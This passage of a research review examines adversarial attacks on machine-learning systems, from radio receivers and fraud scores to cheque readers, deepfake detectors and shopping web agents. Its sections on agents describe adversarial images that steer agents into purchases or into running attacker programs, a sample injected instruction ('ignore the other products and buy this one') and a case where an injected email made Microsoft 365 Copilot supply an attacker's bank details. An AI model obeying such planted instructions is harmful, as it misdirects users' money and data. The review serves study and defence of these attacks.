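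Using more surrogates raised the error rate proportionally more when the signal was clear. Going from four surrogates to ten raised it from 9.6% to 12.4% with a moderately noisy signal, and from 0.05% to 1.4% with a much clearer one. With ten surrogates, an older attack that also relies on random shifts did equally well on the noisy signal but reached only 0.8% on the clear one.

*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows much more. Four adversaries, each with 16 antennas, attack four receivers at once. They are synchronised with the transmitter, know where the receivers are and have estimates of the signal paths to them. One neural network sets each adversary's power to limit stray interference, which might reveal the attack, and another generates the perturbations. In simulation, this attack fooled the receivers more often than five rival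 methods did. The paper gives the success rates only in charts, and they include messages that noise alone would have corrupted.

The title calls these attacks "undetectable", but the evidence is that the attacked signal stayed closer to the clean signal than it did under rival methods. A real receiver has no clean copy to compare against, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the attack against a separate detector. They also call the attacks "targeted", meaning aimed at a particular receiver.

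None of these three studies forced a receiver to decode a message of the attacker's choice. Any wrong message counted as a success.

Choosing the message is harder because the attacker does not know what the transmitter is sending. Suppose a BPSK transmitter sends each bit as +1 or −1, and the attacker wants the receiver to read −1 in either case. To flip a +1, the attacker must add a value below −1, which takes more power than the signal. At −6 dB, the perturbation has half the signal's amplitude, so it turns +1 into +0.5, which the receiver still reads as +1 unless noise pushes it below zero. An attacker with enough power to impose a message could do the same to a conventional receiver, so the neural network's weakness would hardly matter.

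Attacks on speech recognition show what an attacker can do with more control over the input. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that any recording can be altered to produce any chosen transcription, with 100% success and only slight distortion. The attacker has the whole recording in advance and can change every part of it.

### Sending a meaning instead of exact bits

In semantic communication, the transmitter's network compresses a picture, sentence or recording into a short code that keeps what matters for the receiver's task. The receiver's network reconstructs something similar to the original or names what was in the picture. Small errors in the code are acceptable as long as the meaning is preserved.

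Semantic communication is still mostly in the laboratory. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) call the field "nascent" in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*. They note that 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, included two semantic communication use cases in its first technical report on 6G. These use cases describe what a future network might do and are a long way from deployment.

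Much of the current research on attacks is about degrading the receiver's output. In Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener (2026), *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay*, the attacker controls a relay that forwards signals to the receiver. The attacker knows the weights of the receiver's classifier and uses the relay to add a perturbation that makes the classifier's answer as uncertain as possible. The attacks in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) are designed to degrade the reconstructed image or the receiver's answer, without steering either towards a particular false result.

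Zhang and colleagues question whether semantic systems are especially fragile. They found that an attacker needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power to distort the output of a semantic system as to cause the same distortion in a conventional one. Their explanation is that developers train the decoder on noisy signals, which makes it smooth. If the decoder never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor G, the attacker's power must be at least

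(√D₁ − √D₀)² / G²

Here D₀ is the distortion without an attack and D₁ is the distortion the attacker wants. Halving G therefore quadruples this minimum.

This seems to contradict the Hamming-code comparison, but the two experiments used different kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs for the conventional code, targeting groups of bits that its checks protect poorly, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson reused a perturbation made for an autoencoder. The codes and the measures of damage also differ, so it remains unclear which kind of system is more robust in general.

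The risk of falsification also depends on how a system fails. A conventional decoder can often detect that its checks have failed and request the message again, whereas a semantic decoder normally produces some picture or label whatever it receives. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) warns that small changes to the signal might alter a label or command even when the receiver decodes the packets successfully.

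### Attacks that choose the content

Some attacks on semantic systems force a chosen result. *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (2022) applied FGSM to a system that sends pictures for the receiver to classify, and found that targeted attacks could often change a picture's label to one the attacker chose. The attacker needs the weights of the transmitter, receiver and classifier to compute the gradient through all three. For speech, Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025) in which nearly inaudible perturbations caused controlled transcription errors over realistic wireless channels.

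An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that a particular signal triggers later. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which two transmitters send small photographs to one receiver. In some training steps, the attacker added a fixed, weak radio pattern and replaced the second transmitter's correct label with one the attacker wanted. After training, the same pattern made the receiver give that label to the second transmitter's photographs, while the first transmitter's labels were hardly affected.

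The attack failed when the pattern arrived with a different delay than in training. Training with varied delays mostly solved this, keeping 92% to 95% of the original success rate in one setting. Access is a larger obstacle, because the attacker must both transmit the pattern during training and get the false labels into the training data. This is a poisoning attack, so it does not show that someone could force a label on a receiver whose training they could not influence.

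Xi and Zhu come closest to falsifying a message in transit. Their attacker sits between the sender and the receiver, intercepts the code for a picture and replaces it. To turn a cat into a tiger, one version of the attack decodes the picture and uses CLIP to compare it with the text "A photo of a tiger". It then changes the code in small steps:

z′ = z − η ∇L

Here z is the code, η is the step size and L is a loss that falls as the picture matches the text better. The attacker repeats the step and sends the final code to the receiver. A second version of the attack edits the code with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. Both versions produced convincing pictures of tigers and dogs in the examples shown, but Xi and Zhu give no success rates. They also claim that the attacks are hard to detect, but they report no test of a detector.

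The attacker can read and replace everything on an error-free digital link, and knows the encoder and decoder because every device uses the same ones. The attacker could therefore run a photograph of a tiger through the public encoder and send the result. The gradient method may help to keep the original background, but the false message gets through because the system never checks where the code came from. The attack does not depend on a receiver error, since the receiver correctly decodes what it was sent.

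### Recognising a radio by its hardware

The remaining way to falsify a message is to fake its sender. Small manufacturing differences between radios slightly distort their signals without affecting the content, and a neural network can learn to recognise a device from these distortions. Researchers have proposed this as a cheap way to authenticate simple devices such as sensors.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded signals from two groups of ten LoRa (long-range, low-power) radios. Networks trained on the first group identified its devices correctly more than 92% of the time. The researchers then used PGD, with full knowledge of a network, to make packets from the second group look as if they came from one chosen device. The network attributed 21.3% of packets to that device at −30 dB, 71.6%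 at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB.

PGD needs a new perturbation for each packet, so the black-box tests used universal perturbations. When the surrogate and target were different networks trained on the same radios, the target misidentified between 49.4% and 90.1% of packets. Attacks transferred best between two types of recurrent network and less well when one network was convolutional.

Many of these rates stop at about 90% because a strong universal perturbation makes every packet look as if it came from the same device. The tenth of packets that did come from that device still count as correct. This is a kind of impersonation, but the attacker does not choose which device the packets imitate.

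In the most demanding test, the surrogate had a different architecture from the target and was trained on the other group of radios, and the perturbation began only after the attacker would have had time to detect the packet. At −18 dB, the target still misidentified 81.7% of packets, about 81 percentage points more than with random noise of the same power. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for this test.

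Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably impersonate any device without knowing the target model's architecture. Their transfer tests do not establish this, because they counted any wrong identity as a success. In the most demanding test, the surrogate had not been trained on the target model's devices, so it had no output for the device an attacker might want to imitate.

The tests also did not include a live attack. The packets came from real radios, but Ma and colleagues added the perturbations in software, after the receiver had converted each signal into a picture of its frequencies over time. A real attacker would have to transmit a signal that produced the same change after this conversion. All the altered packets also came from devices the network had been trained to recognise. A network with ten possible answers will attribute even a packet from an unknown device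 to one of its ten devices, so a practical system needs a further check to reject unknown devices. The study did not test whether an attack could get past such a check.

### What a message authentication code stops

Cryptography already protects many messages against forgery, which is the main objection to all these scenarios. With a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sensor uses the key and the text "valve closed" to compute a short tag and sends it with the message. The control room computes the tag again from the text it received and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

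Suppose an attack makes a neural receiver decode "valve closed" as "valve open". The tag sent with the original message no longer matches, and the attacker cannot work out the right one without the key. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) chance of being correct. The receiver's gradients do not help, because they contain no information about which tag is correct. The attacker can still block communication by corrupting the message so that the control room rejects it.

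Even with an authentication code, a recorded message with its valid tag will pass again later unless the system also checks a counter or the time. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) lists such replays among the threats to semantic communication systems. The code also protects a message only from the moment the sender computes the tag, so the receiver will accept as genuine a picture that an attacker altered earlier.

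An ordinary tag works only if the receiver recovers exactly the bits the sender tagged. On the error-free link that Xi and Zhu assume, the tag would expose the replaced code. But some semantic systems turn a picture directly into radio signals, and the receiver recovers only an approximation. If it checked that approximation against an ordinary tag computed on the original, it would reject nearly every picture, even without an attacker.

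*SignDeepSC* (2026) offers a partial substitute for text. The transmitter sends a compact summary of the meaning over a separate channel to help the receiver reconstruct the sentence. Under a strong PGD attack, this method did better than the others tested, but it scored only 0.237 for matching the original wording, where 1 is a perfect match. It also works only if the separate channel is well protected.

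### Signals without a code

Some radio signals have no authentication code. Aircraft, for example, broadcast their positions through ADS-B, which does not authenticate its messages. But an attacker can forge these messages without an adversarial example, by using an ordinary transmitter to send a false position in the correct format. A conventional receiver will decode it correctly.

Adversarial examples become relevant if messages carry no authentication code and the receiver instead uses a neural network to identify the sender's hardware. The attacker then has to write a false message and disguise the radio that sends it. This is the most plausible way for a method developed on images to help forge a message, because the network is the only check on the sender. If the receiver also checks an authentication code, fooling the network is not enough. LoRaWAN, the usual network protocol for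 LoRa radios like those in the experiment, already adds a 32-bit authentication code to its messages.

To demonstrate the complete attack, someone would have to transmit a false message from an unknown radio and have a working receiver accept it as coming from a chosen device. The experiment with LoRa radios tested only part of this, on recorded signals from known devices.

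## Whether an attack can fabricate a transaction, a claim or an account entry

A receiver that checks a message authentication code rejects a forged message even if an attack has fooled its neural network. Card payments have similar protection, but company accounts and insurance claims have less, because the people who submit them often have a reason to falsify them.

### What a fraud score decides in a card payment

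When a customer pays in a shop, the chip on the card uses a secret key to compute a short code from the amount, the date and other details. The shop's terminal sends this code and the payment details to the customer's bank for authorisation. The bank checks that the code is correct, that nobody has reported the card stolen and that the account has enough money. A model also scores the payment for fraud. The shop gets the bank's answer within seconds. If the bank approves the payment, the money moves later, when the banks settle the day's payments. Online there is usually no chip code, so the customer enters the card number, expiry date and security code, and sometimes confirms the payment in the bank's app.

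The fraud model can only stop a payment that someone has already requested. Suppose a thief has the details of 100 stolen cards, and the banks have blocked 60 of them. The fraud model refuses payments on 30 of the other 40, so 10 go through. With an attack that always evades the model, all 40 go through, but the banks still refuse payments on the 60 blocked cards. The attack also cannot produce a chip payment without the chip's secret key.

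Evasion helps a thief more when the bank uses the score to decide which online payments the customer must confirm in the app. If the thief's payment gets a low score, they avoid a check they would have failed. They still need the card details first, just as the attacker in the study by Carminati and colleagues needed malicious software on the victim's device.

### Journal entries that look normal

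Someone inside a company may be able to write false records directly. Companies record each invoice or payment as a journal entry, and auditors use software to search these entries for signs of fraud. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as flagging entries made outside office hours, and others look for statistically unusual entries.

Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, describe how an employee could generate false entries to get past this software. The employee copies the company's entries and uses them to train an adversarial autoencoder, which consists of three networks. An encoder turns each entry into a point on a plane, and a decoder turns the point back into an entry. A third network, the discriminator, pushes the encoder to arrange the points in a chosen pattern, here 25 clusters.

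The researchers trained such a system on 307,457 lines from one organisation's accounts. Each cluster represented one kind of transaction, such as supplier invoices or automatic payments. Moving a point within a cluster changed details such as the amount. The employee can therefore look for a point that decodes to the entry they want and that the discriminator rates as typical.

In one example, a company requires approval for amounts above $25,000. An employee replaces an invoice for $47,632.45 with five entries of between $2,381.62 and $19,052.98, which add up to the same total. These amounts are 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% of the invoice, to the cent. A network is unlikely to have produced such round shares, so someone probably calculated them, and a dishonest bookkeeper could do the same with a calculator.

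In the other example, a payment of 8,920 stands out because the company rarely uses the account it was booked to. The employee adds 15 similar payments to make the account look busier. Judging by the amounts shown, these total well over 100,000, and they would not match the company's bank statements unless the company had actually paid out the money.

Schreyer and colleagues illustrate the method with these examples but do not measure how often audit software misses the entries. The employee must already be able to read, delete and post entries in the accounting system, and could use that access to falsify the accounts without a neural network. The method also borrows little from attacks on images, because "adversarial" here refers to training networks against each other, and the employee never computes a perturbation against the auditor's software.

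### Higher earnings with a lower fraud score

Projected gradient descent (PGD), an image attack, can help a company choose which false figures to report. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the annual reports that listed American companies must file. The attacker is the company itself, which wants to report higher earnings per share without looking fraudulent.

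The measure of fraud is the M-score, a published formula that combines eight ratios from a company's accounts. A score above −1.78 suggests the company has manipulated its earnings, while a score of −2.50 suggests it probably has not.

Simply inventing sales tends to raise both numbers. Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 and its customers owe it 100, the same as last year. If its other ratios are also unchanged and its profit equals the cash it took in, its M-score is −2.48. The company now invents 100 of sales on credit. Sales rise to 1,100 and the amount owed to 200, so the unpaid share of sales goes from 10% to 18.2%. The ratio of this year's share to last year's rises from 1 to 1.82, and the formula gives that ratio a weight of 0.92. This change alone raises the score by 0.75 to −1.73, past the warning level.

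The company therefore has to combine several false figures. With the help of accountants and a lawyer, the researchers listed manipulations seen in real frauds, such as moving an expense to another category or recording maintenance as the purchase of new equipment. Most of these manipulations change two items together, and the program recalculates every total that depends on them, much as the attack on loan records recalculates the instalment.

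Ordinary PGD did poorly because it tended to improve either earnings or the M-score at the expense of the other. The new version compares how far each has moved from its starting value and gives most of the weight to the one doing worse. If earnings have risen a lot but the M-score has risen too, the next step focuses almost entirely on lowering the M-score.

The test used 979 annual reports from companies with confirmed fraud. The budget limits how much the attack may change any single item.

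| Budget | Both goals met, PGD on earnings alone | Both goals met, new attack | Average change in earnings per share, new attack | Average change in M-score, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 49% | +33% | −9% |
| 10% | 12% | 61% | +43% | −12% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% | +52% | −14% |
| 40% | 9% | 64% | +58% | −16% |

According to the abstract, a company could inflate its earnings by 100% to 200% in about half of cases. The average changes are much smaller, and the 200% figure is partly a result of how Raff and colleagues measure change. They divide each change by the average size of the old and new values, so a rise in earnings from $1.00 to $1.81 per share counts as 58%. Any change from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, the maximum, even if the loss and the profit are one cent each.

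The attack also counts as successful if the M-score falls at all, even if it stays above the warning level. A 16% fall would take one company from −1.60 to about −1.88, below the warning level, but another from −1.40 only to about −1.64, which is still above it.

The researchers calculated a second fraud score to see whether the false reports would also pass a check that the attack was not designed for. Between 27% and 37% of the reports met all three goals. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the second score improved in only 53% to 56% of reports, and the combined rates are about what one would expect if that improvement were independent of the other two goals. When the attack included the second score from the start, 43% to 63% of reports met all three goals.

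Unlike most white-box attacks, this one requires only knowledge an attacker could realistically have, because anyone can look up the formula. It also produces false content, so a method from image research does help with fabrication here. But the company's managers must already be willing and able to file false accounts. Raff and colleagues say the method does not help a company get through an audit, where someone may ask for the invoices behind the sales.

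### A mammogram altered for an insurance claim

*Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) considers a patient with a benign breast tumour who wants the larger payment due for a malignant one. The patient, or someone helping them, alters the mammogram before the insurer's model processes it.

The researchers had no access to an insurer's model, so they trained their own network on a public collection of 64 benign and 52 malignant cases. They attacked it with PGD, using its weights. Accuracy fell from 96% to 69% with a perturbation budget of 0.005 and to 51% with a budget of 0.010. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the larger budget is about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

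These figures combine two kinds of error: benign tumours that the network classified as malignant, and malignant ones that it classified as benign. Only the first helps the claimant, so the figures do not give the success rate of a false claim. Amerirad and colleagues also write that healthy people might submit false claims, but every image in the experiment showed an abnormality.

The original 96% may be too high as well. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 123 images, but the collection has only 116 suitable ones. The researchers had enlarged the collection by rotating the pictures, so the test set probably included rotated copies. If other copies of the same pictures were in the training data, the test was easier than one on new patients would be.

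The claimant must control the image at some point between the scanner and the insurer, and the insurer must rely on the image alone. Amerirad and colleagues acknowledge that other medical data about the patient would make the fraud easier to notice. A claim for cancer treatment would normally come with a biopsy result and hospital bills, so the claimant would have to forge those too or find a doctor willing to help.

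Photographs of a damaged car or a flooded kitchen have fewer supporting records. But, as with the photographs of moles, a claimant could send a picture of worse damage instead of altering the pixels.

### Cheques that software misreads

With cheque deposits, a misread image can lead more directly to a false amount of money. Many banks let customers photograph a cheque with a phone, and software reads the amount. For *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Balkanski, Chase and colleagues licensed such software from companies that supply most of the major US banks.

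FGSM does not work well here because the software first converts the picture to pure black and white. A small change in a grey value disappears in this conversion, just as a small step from one merchant code often leads back to the same code. The attack instead flips pixels between black and white. It tries many flips, keeps the one that most reduces the software's confidence in the correct amount, and repeats. To hide the changes, it flips only pixels on the edges of the writing.

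The software uses one reader for the amount in figures and another for the amount in words, and flags the cheque if their answers differ. The attack therefore has to make both readers give the same wrong answer. It first lowers their confidence in the true amount, then picks the wrong amount that scores highest on both and pushes each reader's output towards it.

The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques. In one case, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both readings. On the cheques that the software misread with high confidence, the attack flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, in pictures 1,000 pixels wide.

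This is close to fabricating a transaction, because the bank could credit money that nobody agreed to pay. However, the attack produces whichever wrong amount is easiest to reach, which may be lower than the true one. The fraudster also needs a genuine cheque, and the person who wrote it may notice the wrong amount on their statement.

The attack does not use a surrogate model. It needed an average of 1,615 queries for the amount in figures and 8,757 for the amount in words, and the software had to return its confidence each time. A customer could not get this information by depositing the same cheque thousands of times. Someone with a licensed copy of the software could prepare the altered image in advance, but would have to know that the bank used the same software with similar settings. The researchers altered digital images and did not print them. They suggest that a fraudster could replace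 the phone's camera input with a stored file.

### Faces in identity checks

Banks must verify who is opening an account, and many do this remotely by comparing a selfie or short video with an identity document. A fraudster can use a deepfake to imitate the person on the document. Zeng and colleagues' survey of financial AI lists this as a threat to identity checks. If the bank also uses a deepfake detector, the fraudster can add a perturbation so that the detector classifies the fake face as real.

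The deepfake supplies the false identity, and the perturbation only helps it pass one of the checks. The fraudster also needs the document and a way to feed the altered picture into the bank's app. The perturbation must survive any compression along the way, and the face must still match the document.

Published transfer rates between detectors vary widely. In Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, PGD with a budget of 9/255 succeeded 99.6% of the time against the detector it was computed on and 89.8% of the time against other detectors. On pictures from a second collection, the rates were 65.1% and 66.7%. These rates are far higher than the averages of 7% and 20% in the study of 60 detectors.

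Part of the difference probably comes from the training data. All five detectors were trained on the same collection, even in the second test, which Serrano and colleagues present as one where the attacker and defender have different data. Only the attacked pictures came from a different collection. The reported success rate also includes pictures that a detector would have misclassified without an attack. The second collection must have contained many of these, because the detectors ranked a fake above a real picture there only about 80% of the time before the attack.

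Adversarial training helped mainly on the original collection of pictures. Training on PGD examples from several surrogates cut the success rate of attacks transferred between different detectors from 69% to 14% on that collection, but only from 56% to 54% on the second. Training on FGSM examples from the detector's own architecture raised the rate on the second collection to 66%. These rates are averages over three kinds of attack.

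Attacks are also getting better at transferring between architectures. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose and combine five kinds of attack. It computes the perturbation on three convolutional detectors and tests it on two transformers without querying them beforehand. It reports a clear improvement over earlier methods.

All these experiments used research detectors and stored pictures. They make it plausible that a perturbation could defeat the deepfake detector in a commercial identity check, but they don't show how often a fraudster would pass the whole check.

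### Agents that choose what to buy from a picture

An AI agent that shops on someone's behalf can make valid payments with that person's credentials, so an attacker who misleads it does not need to steal a card or break a secret key. Sellers can reach the agent through the product photographs they upload.

Many web agents work from screenshots. The agent's software finds the clickable items on a page and labels each one. A vision-language model receives the screenshot and outputs an action such as "Click [3]", which the software then carries out.

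Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single picture on a page, such as a product photo or a tutor's profile picture, so that the agent would choose that item. This is difficult because the attacker does not know where the item will appear or which number it will get. If the attack makes the model answer "Click [3]" but the item is number 5, the agent clicks on something else.

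The researchers solved this by placing the picture in many positions and among many competing items while they computed the perturbation, each time targeting the number the item had on that version of the page. They also analysed the agent's code to find which words of the model's answer determine the click, and optimised the perturbation for only those words. In their tests, their attack succeeded 92% of the time, compared with about 17% for an earlier attack that always targeted the same number.

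In a test on 13 public websites, one of the agents carried out each task from the user's request to the end. The researchers replaced the picture only in their own browser and included only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack. In 87% of runs, the agent chose the attacker's item and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider.

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested whether a picture could override an explicit instruction about price. Each of their 200 scenarios had one cheap and one expensive product, and the user asked for the cheapest. The attack altered the photo of the expensive product to make the model more likely to click on that product and to move the model's internal representation of the photo closer to those of typical low-cost goods. When the agent explained its choice, it sometimes acknowledged the price but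 still described the product as the basic option.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacked an agent that controls a whole computer. The attacker hides a perturbation in a desktop background or a social media post. When the agent takes a screenshot that includes it, the model writes a short program chosen by the attacker, and the agent's software runs it. The programs in the experiment filled up the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website. The researchers did not test payments, but an agent that runs any program it writes could presumably also make a payment if the user was logged in to a bank.

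| Study | What counts as success | Model's weights known | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The agent clicks on the attacker's item | 85–96% | 81–94% for closely related models, 4.5–24% for other families |
| Qian and Kang | The agent picks the expensive product | 79–82% | 35–41% for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Aichberger and colleagues | The model writes the exact program | 100% on new tasks and screens with the least random setting | Did not transfer effectively to another version of Llama |

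As with the deepfake detectors, attacks transferred best between similar models, but similarity did not guarantee transfer. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one picture for three versions of Llama 3.2, and it failed on a fourth. Their task was harder than choosing an item, because a single wrong word in the program counted as a failure.

The table's rates for the commercial models come from a test that was easy for the attacker. The agent made a single choice between two products, and the attacker knew the page layout. Qian and Kang also used two surrogates together. With only one, the attack succeeded 9% to 13% of the time, within the range Han and colleagues found between families.

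*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) also reports that perturbations computed on several surrogates, all CLIP models, succeeded 65.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 70% on Qwen-2.5VL. But this test measured only whether the attack changed what the model perceived in the picture, which is the first step towards changing what an agent buys.

Newer models have replaced all the commercial models in these tests, so the rates cannot be applied to the agents people use now. The attacks that use a model's weights still matter to anyone who runs an agent on a public model, because an attacker can download the same model.

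### Hidden instructions and altered pictures

A seller could also try to mislead an agent with a prompt injection, which places an instruction such as "ignore the other products and buy this one" where the agent will read it, perhaps in a product description or in page text that people cannot see. This requires no gradient or surrogate model, and it can work on many models because they all process the same language. But a filter can search for suspicious text, which an adversarial perturbation does not contain.

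The experiments do not settle which method works better. Han and colleagues found that injected text succeeded only 5% to 10% of the time, but they had adapted it from an older attack designed for filling in forms. Qian and Kang found that pictures with a visible "Best Deal" label fooled the three commercial models 13% to 19% of the time, and pop-ups 18% to 22%. Both did better than a perturbation computed on one surrogate and worse than one computed on two. For most sellers, a misleading label would be much easier to make than a perturbation.

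An alteration to a picture must also still work after the website processes the file, because shops often resize and compress the photos that sellers upload. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which proposes a way to clean pictures before an agent sees them, simulates this in its tests by halving the altered photo's resolution, compressing it and enlarging it again.

The seller gains less from this attack than a thief would from a stolen card, because the agent buys a real product at the listed price and the user may be able to return it. But the user's bank would have little reason to refuse the payment, since the credentials are genuine and the purchase may look normal.

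Some defences do not require a model that resists every perturbation. Qian and Kang cut the attack's success rate to below 10% by combining a more robust image encoder with a check before the agent acts, but the agent also made more mistakes on unaltered pages. A spending limit enforced outside the model would cap the loss even if the attack succeeded.

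## What is known of attacks outside the laboratory

Incident records describe large thefts from systems that rely on machine learning, mostly carried out with deepfakes, forged documents and stolen identities. None of the records described below mentions a criminal computing an adversarial perturbation.

### Five steps of evidence

Suppose someone reports an attack that gets payments past a fraud detector. How much this tells a bank depends on the conditions of the test. The evidence grows stronger in five steps:

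1. The attack works on a public dataset. This shows that changes to the input can change a model's answer, and other researchers can check the result. But the model may be much simpler than a bank's, and the altered payments may be impossible.
2. It works with valid records. The altered payments obey the rules of the data, so a bank's software would accept them for scoring.
3. It works without access to the target. A thief who has neither the bank's model nor its training data could still prepare the attack.
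4. It works on a live system with its other defences. The payment has to pass fixed rules, identity checks and human reviewers as well as the model, and the bank may block the card after a failed attempt.
5. Investigators record a crime in which someone used it. This adds evidence of motive, because a criminal found the attack worth the trouble when easier methods were available.

A test can meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one. For example, a company that attacks its own live product may know things about it that no criminal would. And the record of a crime may show how much money disappeared but not what deceived the system.

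MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a simpler three-level scale. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research and "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, such as an exercise in which friendly experts play the attacker. It is "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

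MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives the rating Demonstrated to white-box attacks, black-box attacks that query the target, and attacks transferred from a surrogate model. It gives the higher rating, Realized, to "manual modification", in which the attacker edits the input by hand and may rely on trial and error.

These ratings can lag behind events. ATLAS rates deepfake-assisted phishing as Feasible, although the same entry cites reports of frauds that cost tens of millions of dollars. The rating for transferred attacks is therefore weak evidence that no criminal has tried one. High ratings can also mislead. ATLAS rates obtaining "adversarial AI attack implementations" as Realized, but that category includes ordinary software not designed to attack models.

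### Recorded cases

Of the 40 ATLAS case studies numbered 6 to 45, which date from 2016 to 2025, MITRE classes 12 as incidents and 28 as exercises. In eight of the incidents, nobody tried to make a model misjudge an input. Some attackers stole login details for AI services, for example, and others hid malicious code in shared software. In another of the eight, a case of data poisoning, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write abusive messages by sending it many of their own.

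The table lists the other four incidents and three larger frauds. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes the tax fraud. Some of these researchers later attacked the fraud score for company reports. The voice-clone and Arup cases come from news-based reports that ATLAS cites, and their details are less certain.

| Date | Target | Method | Reported loss |
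|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A bank manager in Hong Kong | Cloned voice | $35 million |
| 2020–21 | California's unemployment benefits | Stolen identities, forged driving licences and wigs | At least $3.4 million |
| Reported in 2021 | A Chinese tax office | Stolen photographs and deepfakes | $77 million |
| 2022 | A commercial phishing detector | Logos edited by hand | None given |
| 2024 | Staff of the engineering firm Arup | Deepfake of the finance chief | $25 million |
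| 2024 | Identity checks at financial services | Deepfake tool on sale to criminals | None given |
| 2025 | AI programs that analyse malware | Hidden text instruction | None given |

The phishing case is the closest to an adversarial example. A phishing page imitates a real website to collect passwords. The detector combined several image classifiers, each for a different warning sign. In the detector's logs, the Norton Research Group found pages whose makers had altered the brand logos in simple ways. The classifier for copied brands missed these pages, but the others caught them.

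In the California case, one man filed at least 180 false claims. The identity service ID.me compared each applicant's selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. The man put pictures of himself in wigs on forged licences, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. Both pictures showed the same person, so the face comparison was correct. The error was in accepting the forged licence. In 2023, a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

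In a fact sheet, MITRE calls the $77 million tax fraud an "adversarial attack" on a facial recognition system. According to Raff and colleagues, the thieves stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to imitate the live responses the system expected, and then sent the government false invoices under the stolen identities. The case shows that fooling a face check can lead directly to fraudulent payments, but it is not evidence that anyone used small computed changes to images, because the thieves fooled the system with a convincing fake face.

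The last two incidents in the table involve no confirmed theft. In the first, the security company Cato Networks found a tool on sale called ProKYC that produces fake identity documents and matching deepfake videos. Its entry describes how a buyer could use the tool to open accounts. The second was a malware prototype containing an instruction for any AI program analysing it to report finding no malware. Check Point, another security company, tested the instruction on several models, and it did not work.

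None of the 40 cases concerns a medical model, a radio receiver, an insurance claim, a credit score or a bank's payment-fraud model. The cases come from only one catalogue, which includes only those that someone reported. Raff and colleagues also write that hospitals do not yet seem to suffer from such attacks. Criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and an adversarial attack would take more effort and bring in less money.

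### Tests on working products

Researchers have taken surrogate attacks further than any criminal is known to have done. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security attacked Proofpoint's email filter. The product wrote information about its scoring into the emails it processed, which the researchers used to train a copy of the filter. With the copy, they worked out how to write malicious emails that the live filter scored as safe. Raff and colleagues point out that other parts of Proofpoint's system were not attacked, so the product as a whole still worked. Banks' fraud models are also harder to copy, because banks do not normally tell customers the fraud score of a payment.

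Two other exercises in ATLAS found that attackers do not need a model's weights. In 2021, researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of its own malware detectors using only their knowledge of which features it read. Most of the malware files they altered got past it. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley used the output of commercial translation systems to build copies of them. They computed adversarial sentences on the copies and tried them on the public websites of Google Translate and Systran. The sentences made the services replace chosen words or leave out whole sentences. This changes the content of a message, but the attacker has to supply the original sentence and could usually write a false one instead.

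The exercise closest to fabricating a payment used a prompt injection instead of a perturbation. In 2024, the security company Zenity tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. The researchers emailed an employee false bank details for a supplier. They worded the email to match a search for those details and included an instruction for the assistant to ignore every other source. When the employee asked for the supplier's account number, the assistant gave the attacker's number and cited the email as a reliable source. The employee, believing the answer, might then have used valid credentials to send the money.

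*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks are less effective against real cloud services than published results suggest. It cites recent studies that report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test their attacks.

### The case against worrying about gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known sceptical argument. The paper came out of a 2022 seminar that opened with "Why do so?", a survey of people who build machine-learning systems. The researchers, from universities and companies, could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to fool a model. The edited phishing logos come from their work.

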